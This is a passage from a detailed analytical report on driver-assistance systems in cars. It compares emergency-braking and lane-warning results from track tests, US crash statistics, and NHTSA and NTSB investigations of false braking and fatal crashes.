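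ADAC blames the software that classifies road users more than the sensors. It thinks the Mercedes shows that detection is possible, and that an update should fix the problem in many cases. That seems too optimistic, because the Mercedes succeeded with its own camera and processor, and a Dacia with a cheaper camera might not record enough detail for any network to use.

A better argument for ADAC's view is that the problem can affect both camera-only cars and cars that also have radar, as tv3.lt reports. Reflective strips should make little difference to radar, so a car with radar probably still receives an echo from the dummy. If the car does not brake, its software may require the camera to confirm a person before braking, as SMIRK does. But a bad camera exposure would prevent that confirmation just as a network error would.

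The training data could also be the cause, as they probably were with SMIRK's construction worker. A production network trained on few night images of people in reflective trousers could have a similar weakness, and training it on more of them might fix that. The carmakers could check by replaying the camera images from such a run through the detector and examining its output.

### Rain and fog

Weather is hard to repeat outdoors, so ADAC tested several new cars in a hall that can produce heavy rain, dense fog and different levels of light. The cars drove at 30 km/h towards a stationary car or a crossing pedestrian. 4activeSystems' *ADAC Tests Emergency Braking Assist Systems in Rain and Fog* reports that in dense fog many of the cars did not detect the targets reliably in every run. The Mercedes CLA was again the exception and coped even with fog in darkness. The report gives no figures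 for individual cars, and 4activeSystems has an interest in such tests because it makes the dummies.

A car travelling at 30 km/h can stop in about 4 metres if it brakes at 9 m/s². It travels another 2.5 metres in the time it takes to capture three images at ten per second, so it needs to recognise the dummy only from about 7 metres away. A collision at that speed means that the system failed to recognise the dummy even at very short range, or that it had stopped working. The account treats the second possibility as important because a system that warns the driver when it can no longer detect hazards handles its limits much better than one that gives no warning. A score based only on collisions would rate both systems the same.

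### Cars that turn across the path

Junctions are difficult because the other vehicle moves sideways and may change direction, so the estimated time to collision becomes wrong as soon as an oncoming driver starts to turn.

For *Automatic Emergency Braking Performance in the Context of Common Crash Scenarios* (2022), AAA tested the Chevrolet Equinox, Ford Explorer, Honda CR-V and Toyota RAV4. Every run in which the car turned left in front of another, or met one crossing at a right angle, ended in a crash. AAA reported that even when approaching a car from behind at 64 km/h, the four avoided only 6 of 20 collisions.

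In November 2026, AAA's next junction test included new versions of the Equinox and the Explorer, together with the Hyundai Tucson and the Tesla Model Y. All four 2026 models have emergency braking for junctions as standard. In 74 runs, according to CollisionWeek, they avoided every collision in a standardised left-turn test. But when another vehicle turned into their path, only the Tesla avoided the crash.

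The Tucson also failed to respond in left-turn runs when the driver had not switched on the indicator. This is one of the few track results that point to a particular part of the system. An approaching car looks the same to the camera whether or not the Tucson is signalling, so its detector should work equally well either way. The most likely cause is a rule in the braking logic that uses the indicator as evidence that the driver means to turn. Without such a rule, the car might brake for oncoming traffic that it was never going to cross. But the rule would also keep the car from braking when the driver turns without signalling, and improving the network would not change that.

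### Vans and heavy pickups

A van's camera sits higher than a car's, and a van may need more room to stop. Vans also sell in smaller numbers, which leaves less money for development. IIHS (2026) reported in October that cargo vans and heavy-duty pickups lag behind passenger vehicles in preventing frontal crashes. The ratings below come from Jalopnik's *IIHS Launches New Attack In War To Make Heavy-Duty Trucks And Cargo*.

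| Rating | Pedestrian test | Vehicle-to-vehicle test |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Chevrolet BrightDrop 400, Rivian RCV-Delivery 500 | Mercedes-Benz Sprinter 2500 |
| Acceptable | Mercedes-Benz Sprinter 2500, Ford F-350, Ram 3500 | Chevrolet BrightDrop 400 |
| Marginal | Ford Transit T250, Ram ProMaster 2500, Chevrolet Silverado 3500HD, GMC Sierra 3500 | Rivian RCV-Delivery 500, one of the two Rams |
| Poor | Chevrolet Express 2500, GMC Savana 2500 | All the others |

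Some vehicles did better in one test than in the other. The Rivian was among the best with pedestrians but only marginal with vehicles, and the Ford F-350 was acceptable with pedestrians but poor with vehicles. If weak brakes were the only cause, the same vehicles should do badly in both tests, unless the tests differ greatly in speed. How the systems detect the targets, or when they brake for them, probably contributes too.

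IIHS's *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention* (2023) reports that systems did worse with test targets shaped like trucks and motorcycles than with one shaped like a car. A result with the standard car target therefore does not show how well a system will respond to everything else a driver might hit.

### Lane warnings on an ordinary road

Lane support has had much less independent testing than braking, and the most informative recent test took place on public roads. The British magazine Auto Express drove seven cars along a route in autumn 2026. BMWBlog's *The BMW iX3 Beat Tesla And Volvo In A Seven-Car Driver Assistance* (2026) reports that the BMW gave no false warnings, while the Jaecoo 7 gave false lane alerts. The testers found the Leapmotor B10's systems so bad that they switched them off.

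A Russian-language account of the same test, *Эксперты испытали системы безопасности семи автомобилей на дорогах*, reports 12 lane-keeping warnings from the Leapmotor on a route of about 60 kilometres, or about one every 5 kilometres. Some may have been justified, but most were probably unwanted, because drivers rarely leave their lane by accident that often.

This is weak evidence about lane detection. The magazine drove one example of each car on one route, and its scores combine lane alerts with speed-limit reading and driver monitoring. A false warning can also come from the curve fitting or the warning limit instead of the network. Unlike the track tests of braking, though, this test could reveal false warnings, because most of the drive contained no hazard. AAA's pedestrian test had a dummy on a collision course in every run, so a car that also braked for shadows could still have got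 full marks.

To measure missed lines properly, a tester would have to let the car drift at a fixed sideways speed towards markings of known wear, by day, at night and in the wet, and record how far the car was from the line when the warning came. Reuters' *Tesla Model Y first vehicle to pass new US driver-assistance tests* (2026) describes tests under a programme of the US regulator, NHTSA, that include lane keeping assistance but are graded pass or fail.

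### Designing for a published test

Carmakers know most tests in advance and respond to them. For years IIHS tested emergency braking at 19 and 40 km/h with a single car target in the centre of the lane. It dropped the test in 2022, after nearly every vehicle did well, according to AutoConnectedCar's *More Vehicles Safer with Collision Mitigation at Higher Speeds* (2025). When a tougher version arrived in April 2024, IIHS rated one of the first ten small SUVs good (the Subaru Forester), two acceptable (the Honda CR-V and Toyota RAV4), and the other seven marginal or poor.

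IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025) reports that 22 of the latest 30 vehicles were rated good or acceptable by February 2025, which IIHS calls rapid progress. Part of the increase must come from the choice of vehicles, since the first ten were all small SUVs and the later thirty included a BMW X5 and other expensive models. Much of the rest is probably real improvement, and a car that can stop from a higher speed on a track should also prevent some crashes on the road. The ratings alone cannot show whether a car has become better at recognising hazards in general or only those in the test.

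Results from tests outside the rating protocols are mixed. The Forester, which earned the only good rating in 2024, was also by far the best of the three cars in IIHS's clothing test, which was not part of any rating. The CR-V was rated acceptable but hit most of the dummies at night in the clothing test. Reuters reported in May 2026 that the Tesla Model Y was the first car to pass NHTSA's new tests, which include pedestrian braking. Five months later, the Model Y that ADAC tested was among the five cars that failed with the reflective child dummy, although it may have had different software from the American car.

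Learned perception could do well in a track test because it was trained on images of the test dummy, a problem that older crash tests did not have. Test organisations use a few standard dummies so that their results are comparable. AAA's pedestrian test and ADAC's weather test both used the 4activePA adult, which any carmaker can buy and film. If those films end up among the training images, a form of leakage, the network could learn to recognise this dummy's jacket and gait far more reliably than it recognises people. There is no public evidence that a carmaker has done this, deliberately or otherwise, but nobody outside the company could detect it from a track result.

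AAA's other test conditions were also favourable. The asphalt was dry and flat, the tyres were good, and a dealer had just recalibrated the sensors of every car except the Tesla, whose maker said this was unnecessary. AAA tested only one example of each model. Even the Camry, which avoided a collision in all five night runs, did so too few times to support a claim beyond an avoidance rate of at least about 55 percent, by the formula for failure-free trials.

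More runs are expensive because every mistake damages a dummy or a car. In a 2024 test with a soft car target, AAA did five runs at each speed up to 72 km/h but only three at 89 km/h, where none of the cars still in the test avoided the target. Money may be better spent on varying the runs than on repeating them. ADAC exposed a serious weakness by changing a dummy's clothes, and AAA exposed another by leaving an indicator off. A tester who chose the clothes, speed and lighting at random for each run would learn less about any single condition, but carmakers could not prepare for the exact test.

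Unannounced tests will matter most once ADAC's six cars receive the software updates it has asked for. A carmaker can now add images of the workwear and school bag from the October test to its training data, and a repeat of that test would then probably show a large improvement. Only a test with unannounced clothing could show whether the network had learned to recognise people in reflective clothing or just the two outfits that had caused failures.

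## Crash statistics from cars on the road

Track tests use a few dummies and a driver who follows instructions. Police reports and insurance claims cover ordinary drivers in every kind of traffic and weather, so they can show whether cars with automatic braking or lane warnings crash less. A fair comparison is difficult because these cars tend to be newer, may be driven farther and may attract more careful buyers.

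### Estimating a reduction

One method divides the number of crashes by exposure, the opportunity to crash. Researchers can measure exposure as distance driven or years insured. Insured years are easy to obtain, but by that measure a car driven 5,000 kilometres a year has the same exposure as one driven 50,000.

Quasi-induced exposure needs only crash records. It compares crashes that the function should prevent with a control group of crashes that it should not affect. For AEB, the relevant crash is running into the vehicle ahead, and the usual control is being hit from behind. A car that spends more time in heavy traffic will be hit from behind more often, with or without AEB, so the number of control crashes is used as a proxy for exposure.

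The largest studies of this kind come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA share data and the non-profit MITRE Corporation analyses them. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles from nine carmakers to police reports from 16 US states. Among the cars with AEB, 115,248 had run into another vehicle and 364,432 had been hit from behind. Among those without it, the numbers were 467,649 and 618,350. The odds ratio compares the two groups:

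OR = (115,248 / 364,432) / (467,649 / 618,350) = 0.316 / 0.756 = 0.42

Effectiveness is 1 minus the odds ratio, so the raw counts suggest that AEB prevents 58 percent of these crashes. PARTS's published figure is 49 percent because its statistical model also adjusts for other differences between the groups, such as driver age, speed limit, light conditions, and the car's size and model year.

The effect of model year is especially hard to separate from the effect of AEB, because few recent cars lack AEB. For model years from 2020 onwards, PARTS assumes that cars kept getting safer at the same overall rate as between 2015 and 2019, and subtracts that improvement. The estimates for the newest cars will be wrong if that assumption is.

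PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) used distance driven instead. For two vehicle segments, it obtained each car's mileage from the car's data link or from dealers. PARTS has since said that this work supports using crashes in which the car was hit from behind as the control.

### How large the reductions are

The table shows PARTS's estimates with their 95 percent confidence intervals, next to the unadjusted reductions calculated from its crash counts. The pedestrian row includes cyclists and scooter riders and covers only crashes with a known or possible injury. Lane centring assistance steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane.

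| Function | Relevant crash | Unadjusted reduction | Adjusted reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEB | Running into the vehicle ahead | 58% | 49% (48 to 50) |
| Pedestrian AEB | Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 26% | 9% (3 to 14) |
| Lane departure warning only | Leaving the road | 8% | 2% (−1 to 5) |
| Warning and lane keeping | Leaving the road | 32% | 5% (3 to 8) |
| Warning, lane keeping and centring | Leaving the road | 40% | 4% (1 to 8) |

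The rear-end result is robust. Differences that PARTS did not measure could cancel it only if their effect, on the model's logarithmic scale, were more than three times the combined effect of everything it adjusted for. The lane results are much less robust. For cars with lane centring, the adjustment shrinks the reduction from 40 to 4 percent, and an error of about a tenth in that adjustment could erase the remaining reduction. The control crash, being hit from behind, is also a poorer comparison for lane functions, because it is more common outside the rural areas with high speed limits where cars tend to leave the road.

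Studies using other methods also find a large benefit from AEB. IIHS found that pickups with AEB had 43 percent fewer rear-end crashes per registered vehicle year, as F&I and Showroom reports. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS that analyses insurance data, found that cars with AEB had 13 percent fewer property damage claims, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026). This is consistent with the 49 percent, because such claims also arise from crashes that AEB is not meant to prevent, such as scrapes while parking.

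AEB also makes crashes less severe. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) found 55 percent fewer rear-end crashes with at least a suspected minor injury (interval 54 to 57), and 42 percent fewer with a serious or fatal one (36 to 47). Part of the 55 percent reduction may come from crashes that still happened, but at speeds too low to hurt anyone. PARTS suggests that the most serious crashes more often involve high speeds or impaired drivers, which AEB is not designed to handle. PARTS could not produce a stable estimate for fatal crashes alone. For pedestrian AEB, the reduction in serious and fatal crashes was 10 percent (2 to 18).

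The effectiveness of AEB rose from 46 percent in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 to 52 percent in those from 2021 to 2023. The improvement could come from better networks, better cameras, stronger braking or earlier intervention, and the crash data cannot separate these. The estimate for pedestrian AEB was also higher in newer cars, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.065). The lane functions showed no clear change. All these figures are from the United States. Europe, Japan and Australia have a different mix of roads and crashes, so the percentages may not hold there, even for the same car.

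### Pedestrians by day and at night

IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022) reports that cars with pedestrian AEB had 27 percent fewer pedestrian crashes than cars without it, and 30 percent fewer pedestrian crashes with injuries. The reduction was 32 percent in daylight and 33 percent on lit roads after dark, according to Streetsblog USA (2022). IIHS found no difference between cars with and without the system on unlit roads at night, or on roads with speed limits above 80 km/h. IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022) says that more than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night on unlit roads.

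The IIHS figure of 27 percent lies well outside PARTS's interval of 3 to 14 percent. It comes from *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (Cicchino, 2022), which used both insured years and quasi-induced exposure. The paper studied models on which the system was optional. This removes many differences between models, but people who pay extra for a safety function may also drive more carefully. PARTS included cyclists, whom some of the systems may not have been designed to detect. Its unadjusted figure of 26 percent is close to Cicchino's result, so the choice of adjustments may account for much of the gap.

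PARTS's more recent data, in *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), show different results for darkness. The report lists the share of equipped cars in each type of crash under various conditions, but does not estimate effectiveness. The shares give the following unadjusted reductions.

| Light | Rear-end crashes, AEB | Pedestrian and cyclist crashes, pedestrian AEB |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 58% | 25% |
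| Dark, with street lights | 50% | 33% |
| Dark, without street lights | 49% | 29% |

The benefit is smaller in the dark for rear-end crashes, as PARTS had already found with its adjusted model, but not for crashes with pedestrians and cyclists, even on roads without street lights. The estimate for those unlit roads comes from only 804 pedestrian and cyclist crashes, so sampling error alone gives it a range of about 16 to 40 percent. PARTS's own test found no significant effect of light on the benefit for pedestrians and cyclists.

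The unadjusted figures do not refute the IIHS finding. Newer cars often have better headlights, which help the driver see pedestrians, and an unadjusted comparison counts that benefit as an effect of automatic braking. But Cicchino's study covered nearly 1,500 crashes of cars from model years 2017 to 2020, according to SlashGear's *Tougher auto-braking test may send automakers back to the drawing board*. Only some of those crashes happened on unlit roads, so the study could have missed a modest benefit there. Neither source includes cars as new as the four that avoided AAA's dummy in 12 of 20 night runs in 2025.

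### Why tracks and roads give different numbers

AAA's cars avoided the dummy in 18 of 20 daytime runs, while PARTS found only 9 percent fewer crashes with pedestrians and cyclists among cars with automatic emergency braking. Both numbers can be right, because a track test measures how often automatic braking prevents a collision when the driver does nothing, whereas drivers on the road avoid most of the easily avoided collisions themselves.

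An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose 1,000 pedestrians step in front of cars, 900 in plain view and 100 from behind an obstacle at the last moment. Acting alone, the brake would prevent 98 percent of the plain-view collisions and 5 percent of the others, or 89 percent overall. Drivers without automatic braking avoid 99 percent of the plain-view collisions and 10 percent of the others, leaving 9 plain-view collisions and 90 others. If the brake is equally effective in these remaining cases, it prevents nearly all of the 9 but only 4 or 5 of the 90. The total falls from 99 to about 86, a reduction of 13 percent.

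Speed and road conditions widen the gap. According to AutoConnectedCar, IIHS's current test of braking for vehicles runs at 50 to 69 km/h. Real crashes also happen at motorway speeds. Unadjusted calculations from PARTS's 2026 data show a reduction in rear-end crashes of 58 percent on straight roads and 43 percent on curves. The reduction is also 58 percent on dry surfaces, but only 22 percent on ice or frost. PARTS says poor grip and sensor limits may explain the smaller reduction on winter roads, and that regional differences in equipment may contribute. Grip alone could explain a large drop. If a car can slow at only 1.5 m/s² on ice, it needs about 64 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so a system that starts braking a second before impact can slow it very little.

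The benefit of AEB also depends on the driver. PARTS estimated that it prevented 52 percent of rear-end crashes for drivers under 25 but 35 percent for those aged 75 and over. A forward-facing detector works the same way whoever is driving, so the difference probably comes from the situations these drivers get into and how they respond. PARTS mentions, for example, that other vehicles may change lanes in front of older drivers more often. The driver matters most when a function only warns. Carscoops reports that, in an earlier PARTS study, collision warning alone reduced front-to-rear crashes by 16 percent, compared with 49 percent when the car could also brake.

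A driver may also have switched the function off. PARTS records what the factory installed, so a car with its lane warning off still counts as equipped. It had no data on how many drivers had done this, but it cites earlier research showing that they use lane keeping less than the other functions. If a share u of drivers leave a function on and it prevents a share e of their relevant crashes, the measured reduction is about

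E = u · e

provided that both groups of drivers would otherwise crash equally often. A measured 5 percent could therefore mean that lane keeping prevents 5 percent of road departures when everyone uses it, or 10 percent when half do.

Track results still give some indication of how well AEB works on the road. PARTS compared real crashes with carmakers' results in NHTSA's older braking tests. In one of these tests, a car at 72 km/h approaches another travelling at 32 km/h. Models that failed the tests had less effective AEB on the road. However, models without test results did better than average. PARTS could not establish why, so it advises caution with those groups.

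### From fewer crashes to missed detections

A crash reduction does not reveal how often the learned detector misses something. Extending the formula above, the reduction is roughly

E = u · r · d

where r is the share of relevant crashes that timely braking could prevent and d the share of those in which the car detects the hazard early enough. If every driver leaves AEB on, a reduction of 49 percent could come from a detector that succeeds in 98 percent of cases when braking can prevent half the crashes. It could equally come from a detector that succeeds in only 70 percent of cases when braking can prevent 70 percent of the crashes. These two detectors would need very different safety cases.

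Some comparisons reflect perception more directly than the overall average does. PARTS found AEB less effective when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, bus or large truck. Poor recognition is a plausible cause, because the striking car's brakes are the same in each case and IIHS's track tests had also found weaker responses to targets shaped like motorcycles and trucks. But the samples were small, and PARTS notes that motorcycles also move differently in traffic.

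Failures in rare conditions hardly affect the average reduction. If pedestrian AEB never worked for people in reflective workwear, and they made up 1 percent of the pedestrians hit by cars, the overall reduction would fall from 9.0 to 8.9 percent. That change is too small to notice when the interval runs from 3 to 14 percent. Researchers could check for this problem separately only if the police had recorded clothing. PARTS's pedestrian data for 2026 include only 42 crashes in fog or smoke and 10 on ice.

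Even for children, the data include too few crashes to check whether pedestrian AEB works less well. Research detectors miss children more often than adults in image experiments, so one might expect a larger share of the cars that hit children to have the function. In PARTS's data, 21 percent of the cars that hit a child aged 4 to 9 had it, compared with 25 percent of cars in all the pedestrian and cyclist crashes. The lower share would suggest that it works better for children, but there were only 233 such crashes, and the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way. The data therefore neither confirm nor contradict the image experiments.

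Among people aged 15 to 19, the share was 29 percent, and PARTS could not explain why. Riskier crossing, which would give the car less time to react, seems a more likely cause than worse detection. There is no obvious reason why a detector would miss a 17-year-old more often than a 30-year-old.

False activations can rarely be identified in these statistics. If a car brakes for a shadow and nobody hits it, there is no crash to report. If the car behind does hit it, the police report may describe an ordinary rear-end crash. Quasi-induced exposure also biases the estimate in AEB's favor, because it uses crashes in which the car was hit from behind as the control. If false braking raised the number of such crashes by 2 percent, AEB would have caused about 7,000 of the 364,432 control crashes, yet these would raise its estimated effectiveness by about 1 percentage point. PARTS's mileage study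 makes a large effect of this kind less likely. Driver complaints are better evidence of false braking than crash totals.

Crash statistics are also published too late to check a new network. The August 2026 PARTS study covers cars built by July 2023 and crashes up to September 2023. It identifies the equipment installed at the factory, so it cannot show whether an update has since changed the software.

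Collecting enough crashes to evaluate a single software version would take a long time, and many people would be injured. If an update removed the whole 9 percent benefit of pedestrian AEB, researchers would need about 900 crashes with pedestrians or cyclists to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the loss, even if they knew the old version's performance exactly. In PARTS's main study, all the equipped cars from nine carmakers together had about 4,200 such crashes over nearly eight years.

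### When the outcome is enough

Safety officials can reasonably reply to these objections that people care more about crashes and injuries than about a detector's miss rate. In PARTS's *Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury*, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, presents the results as evidence that the systems save lives and make injuries less severe. Schuyler St. Lawrence of Toyota says they show that investment in active safety is producing benefits. The evidence for fewer injuries is strong, at least in rear-end crashes. The claim that the systems save lives is plausible, but it rests on an estimate that combines deaths with serious injuries.

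For some decisions, crash statistics are better evidence than any laboratory result. A government deciding whether to require AEB needs to know whether cars with it crash less in ordinary use, including when drivers ignore warnings or turn functions off. An insurer setting a premium and a buyer deciding whether to get a car with AEB need to know the same thing. None of them needs to know whether the benefit came from the network, the radar or the brakes.

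PARTS combines camera-only cars with cars that also have radar, and it requires data from at least three carmakers in each vehicle segment so that nobody can identify a single company's results. Its 49 percent figure is good evidence that AEB as a whole is worth having, but it gives almost no help to an engineer who wants to replace a network or remove a radar and needs to know whether the car would still stop after the change.

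## Defect investigations, recalls and crash reports

Files on individual defects and crashes sometimes contain details that crash totals leave out, such as which object the car reported and how long before impact, and how the brake logic responded. Two US agencies publish many of the most detailed files. NHTSA collects complaints, questions manufacturers and can order a recall. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected crashes and makes recommendations, which it cannot enforce.

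NHTSA begins with a preliminary evaluation and upgrades it to an engineering analysis if the agency wants to study further how often a problem occurs and how dangerous it is. Neither step means the agency has found a defect.

### Braking with nothing ahead

In May 2023, NHTSA opened an investigation of Freightliner Cascadia trucks after 18 complaints that AEB had activated with no obstacle in the road. The complainants reported no crashes, but some trucks had stopped completely in their lane, according to Land Line's article *NHTSA*. By October 2025, the agency knew of 347 trucks with such reports (NHTSA, *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors*, 2025). The table compares this case with two involving cars.

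| Vehicles | Number on the road | Reports | Crashes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freightliner and Western Star trucks, 2017–2022 | 250,000 | 347 | 24 | Engineering analysis, still open |
| Honda CR-V and Accord, 2017–2022 | 3.0 million | 278 when the case opened | 47 by April 2024 | Upgraded to engineering analysis in April 2024 |
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, 2021–2022 | 695,000 | 25,900 | 0 | Closed in June 2026 without a recall |

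Daimler Truck North America told NHTSA that most false activations are very short and slow the truck by 8 km/h. Even so, 13 of the reports allege an injury. One involves a fatality, although the same file lists zero deaths.

Some Freightliner drivers described sudden braking as they approached bridges and overhead signs, Trucking Dive reports. In comments on AEB for heavy trucks in general, truckers also mentioned the shadows of overpasses, and guardrails on curves. A bridge can return a strong radar echo that the software misclassifies as a stopped vehicle, while a shadow can cause a false detection only through a camera. A truck approaching a bridge in sunshine meets both, so it is not possible to tell from the driver's account which one triggered the braking.

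Comparing the AEB systems is more informative. Each truck had either one of three versions of Detroit Assurance or a system called OnGuard. The Detroit Assurance versions failed at similar rates, while OnGuard had a significantly lower claim rate on the same models and model years. The cause therefore probably lies in the design of the braking system and not just in the truck or the road, unless the fleets that bought OnGuard were also less likely to complain. The difference could come from the radar, a trained detector or the rule for braking.

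In *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026), a letter sent in April, NHTSA asked Daimler about possible causes including misaligned sensors, interference from other vehicles' radars, the handling of false targets and the thresholds for each stage of braking. Nobody has publicly identified a learned component as the cause.

The Honda case began in February 2022 with 278 complaints, six of which reported a crash, according to NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2022). By the time NHTSA upgraded the investigation, it knew of 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries. There may be more injury incidents than crashes because hard braking can hurt people inside a car that hits nothing. The investigation had covered 1.7 million cars, and the upgrade widened it to nearly 3 million, according to Carscoops.

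According to the agency's later summary, *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, Honda suggested that some customers may not have understood the system and its limitations. This could explain some complaints, since a driver who has judged a gap to be safe may consider a justified intervention false. Checking this would require a recording of what was in front of each car. NHTSA says a separate investigation of the Honda Insight and Passport covers another 475 reports, three of them involving crashes. The agency has not named a trigger or a fault in learned perception in either Honda case.

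### Tesla's phantom braking

The Tesla case concerns adaptive cruise control and the functions built on it, which NHTSA distinguishes from AEB, but it comes closest to connecting false braking with a change in perception. Drivers typically reported losing 16 to 32 km/h within one to three seconds on a fast road, with no vehicle ahead in their lane. The deceleration could therefore have been anywhere from 1.5 m/s², as in ordinary braking, to nearly 9 m/s², as in an emergency stop.

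Many of these events happened in sunshine with shadows on the road. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) also reports that some patterns in Tesla's data matched the company's switch in mid-2021 from cameras and radar to cameras alone. These findings make it reasonable to suspect the camera's perception, but they do not establish that its network mistook shadows for obstacles, because removing the radar also changed how the car confirmed a detection and estimated distance.

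Tesla released two firmware updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022. Reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The updates probably helped, but drivers may also have grown used to the problem and stopped reporting it. NHTSA closed the case because it had found no collisions and considered the hazard low. It said that closing the case was not a finding that no defect exists.

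NHTSA can close an investigation without determining whether a defect exists. It had over 20 reports of false braking in the Fisker Ocean, but the manufacturer went bankrupt and gave incomplete answers to the agency's questions. According to The Brake Report's *Fisker Ocean AEB Investigation Closes*, the agency concluded that the available data did not justify further action.

### Stopped cars at motorway speed

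On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary Honda in San Antonio at 120 km/h, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later, another Mach-E hit a stationary Hyundai in Philadelphia at 117 km/h and pushed it into a stopped Toyota, killing the drivers of the Hyundai and the Toyota. In both crashes, neither the Ford nor its driver braked. Both Fords were using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road with hands off the wheel.

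NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) includes data the car recorded in the Philadelphia crash. Five times a second, the car logged what its combined radar and camera system reported as the vehicle ahead.

| Time before impact | Reported vehicle ahead |
|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.8 s | Moving vehicle, 71 m ahead and to the right |
| 1.6 to 0.6 s | None |
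| 0.4 s | Stationary vehicle, 15 m ahead, confidence 0 |
| 0.2 s | Stationary vehicle, 8 m ahead, confidence 0 |

The moving vehicle was probably a car that had just swerved around the stopped ones. AEB required a confidence of 5 on a scale from 0 to 5, so the late detection could not trigger it. Even if it had, full braking at 9 m/s² from 0.4 seconds before impact would only have reduced the impact speed to about 99 km/h. To avoid the collision, full braking had to begin 1.8 seconds before impact.

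The camera system reported no threat, and its checks for a blocked view found nothing wrong. Yet a stored camera image from one second before impact shows the car about 30 metres ahead. The NTSB thinks the late detection most likely came from the radar alone. There is therefore strong reason to suspect that the camera's detector missed the car. However, the record contains the camera system's conclusion about threats, not the detector's raw output, so the detector may have found the car and a later processing step may have dismissed it.

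The swerving car may also have hidden the stopped car until shortly before the crash. The NTSB could not determine whether it did, because the record covers only two seconds.

Nothing comparable blocked the view in San Antonio. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in the line of sight for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds. But the module that should have stored the perception data recorded nothing, possibly because the crash cut its power. Data from another module show that AEB was switched on and never requested braking. The NTSB named the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing cause, but the data are not enough to tell whether the learned component failed.

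Ford designed its cruise control not to slow down, above 105 km/h, for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. This keeps the car from braking for signs and bridges that look like stopped vehicles. The rule also affected both crashes, since even a perfect detector would not have made the cruise control slow down. Only AEB could still have braked automatically, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems combining radar and camera to detect a stationary target with enough confidence to brake in such conditions.

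The NTSB mostly blamed the drivers. The San Antonio driver looked at the road for at most 0.4 seconds in the last five seconds before the crash, and the Philadelphia driver was drunk, speeding and probably using a phone.

### A pedestrian whose class kept changing

The most detailed public account of a failure to classify a pedestrian is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. It covers the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The car was a Volvo that Uber had modified with its own experimental driving system, and a test operator sat behind the wheel. Because the system was a prototype, the crash cannot show how well any production AEB worked.

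Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from a crossing. The car's sensors included a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and first classified her as a vehicle, according to Fortune (2019). It then switched several times between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) reports that when the system identified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path, 1.2 seconds remained, too little time to brake safely.

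Misclassification does little harm if the car predicts the same movement for every class, but here each change of class reset the predicted path. A tracker needs several positions to estimate an object's sideways speed, and if it discards the earlier ones, it has no record of the object crossing the road. At a normal walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, a person covers nearly 8 metres in 5.6 seconds. That movement alone could have shown that something was crossing, whatever its class.

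The investigators did show that perception failed, since the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, according to Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. But better classification was only one possible remedy. The design also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, according to NTSB findings quoted in Streetsblog USA's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019). Uber could have corrected that omission, and the way class changes affected the predicted path, without retraining any model. It later changed the system extensively.

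### Following the wrong lane lines

Five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla Model X left its lane on a motorway in Mountain View, California, and hit the crash barrier at the start of an exit, killing the driver. Autopilot was steering the car with continuous lane keeping assistance, so the case is more relevant to lane perception than to lane departure warning.

A paved triangle with a painted line on each side separated the main lanes from the exit, which branched off to the left. Autopilot began steering left about 170 metres and 5.9 seconds before the impact, according to CollisionWeek's *NTSB Says Tesla Crash Investigation Demonstrates Limitations Today's ADAS Systems* (2020). It had lost the lines of its own lane and begun to follow lines to the left. About 3.5 seconds before the crash, it again reported a right-hand line with high confidence. According to GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash*,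 it was by then tracking the two edges of the triangle as if they were a lane.

Those edges were real paint, so the detector may have located them correctly while a later step wrongly chose them as the lane boundaries. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* attributes the steering to system limitations and also cites the driver's distraction as a cause of the crash. This shows that lane perception as a whole failed, but a fault in its trained part is only suspected. The high confidence is worrying in either case, because it reflected how clearly the system had detected a line, not whether that line marked the lane.

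A lane departure warning that used the same lines would probably not have activated, because the car was nearly centred between them. Forward collision warning and AEB did not respond to the barrier. Tesla later changed the firmware, including the vision system and the timing of hands-off warnings.

### Recalls and updates

Some recalls involve faults unrelated to perception. Land Line mentions a recent recall by the truck maker Paccar concerning AEB. This may be recall 24V915, which covers 220,764 trucks that can lose anti-lock braking and stability control. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V915* (2026) identifies the affected part as a brake control unit from the supplier Bendix. NHTSA also describes an equipment recall, apparently for the same fault, which it attributes to electrical noise, and warns that collision mitigation may also stop working. A truck with this fault could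 fail to brake reliably even if its detector found every vehicle ahead.

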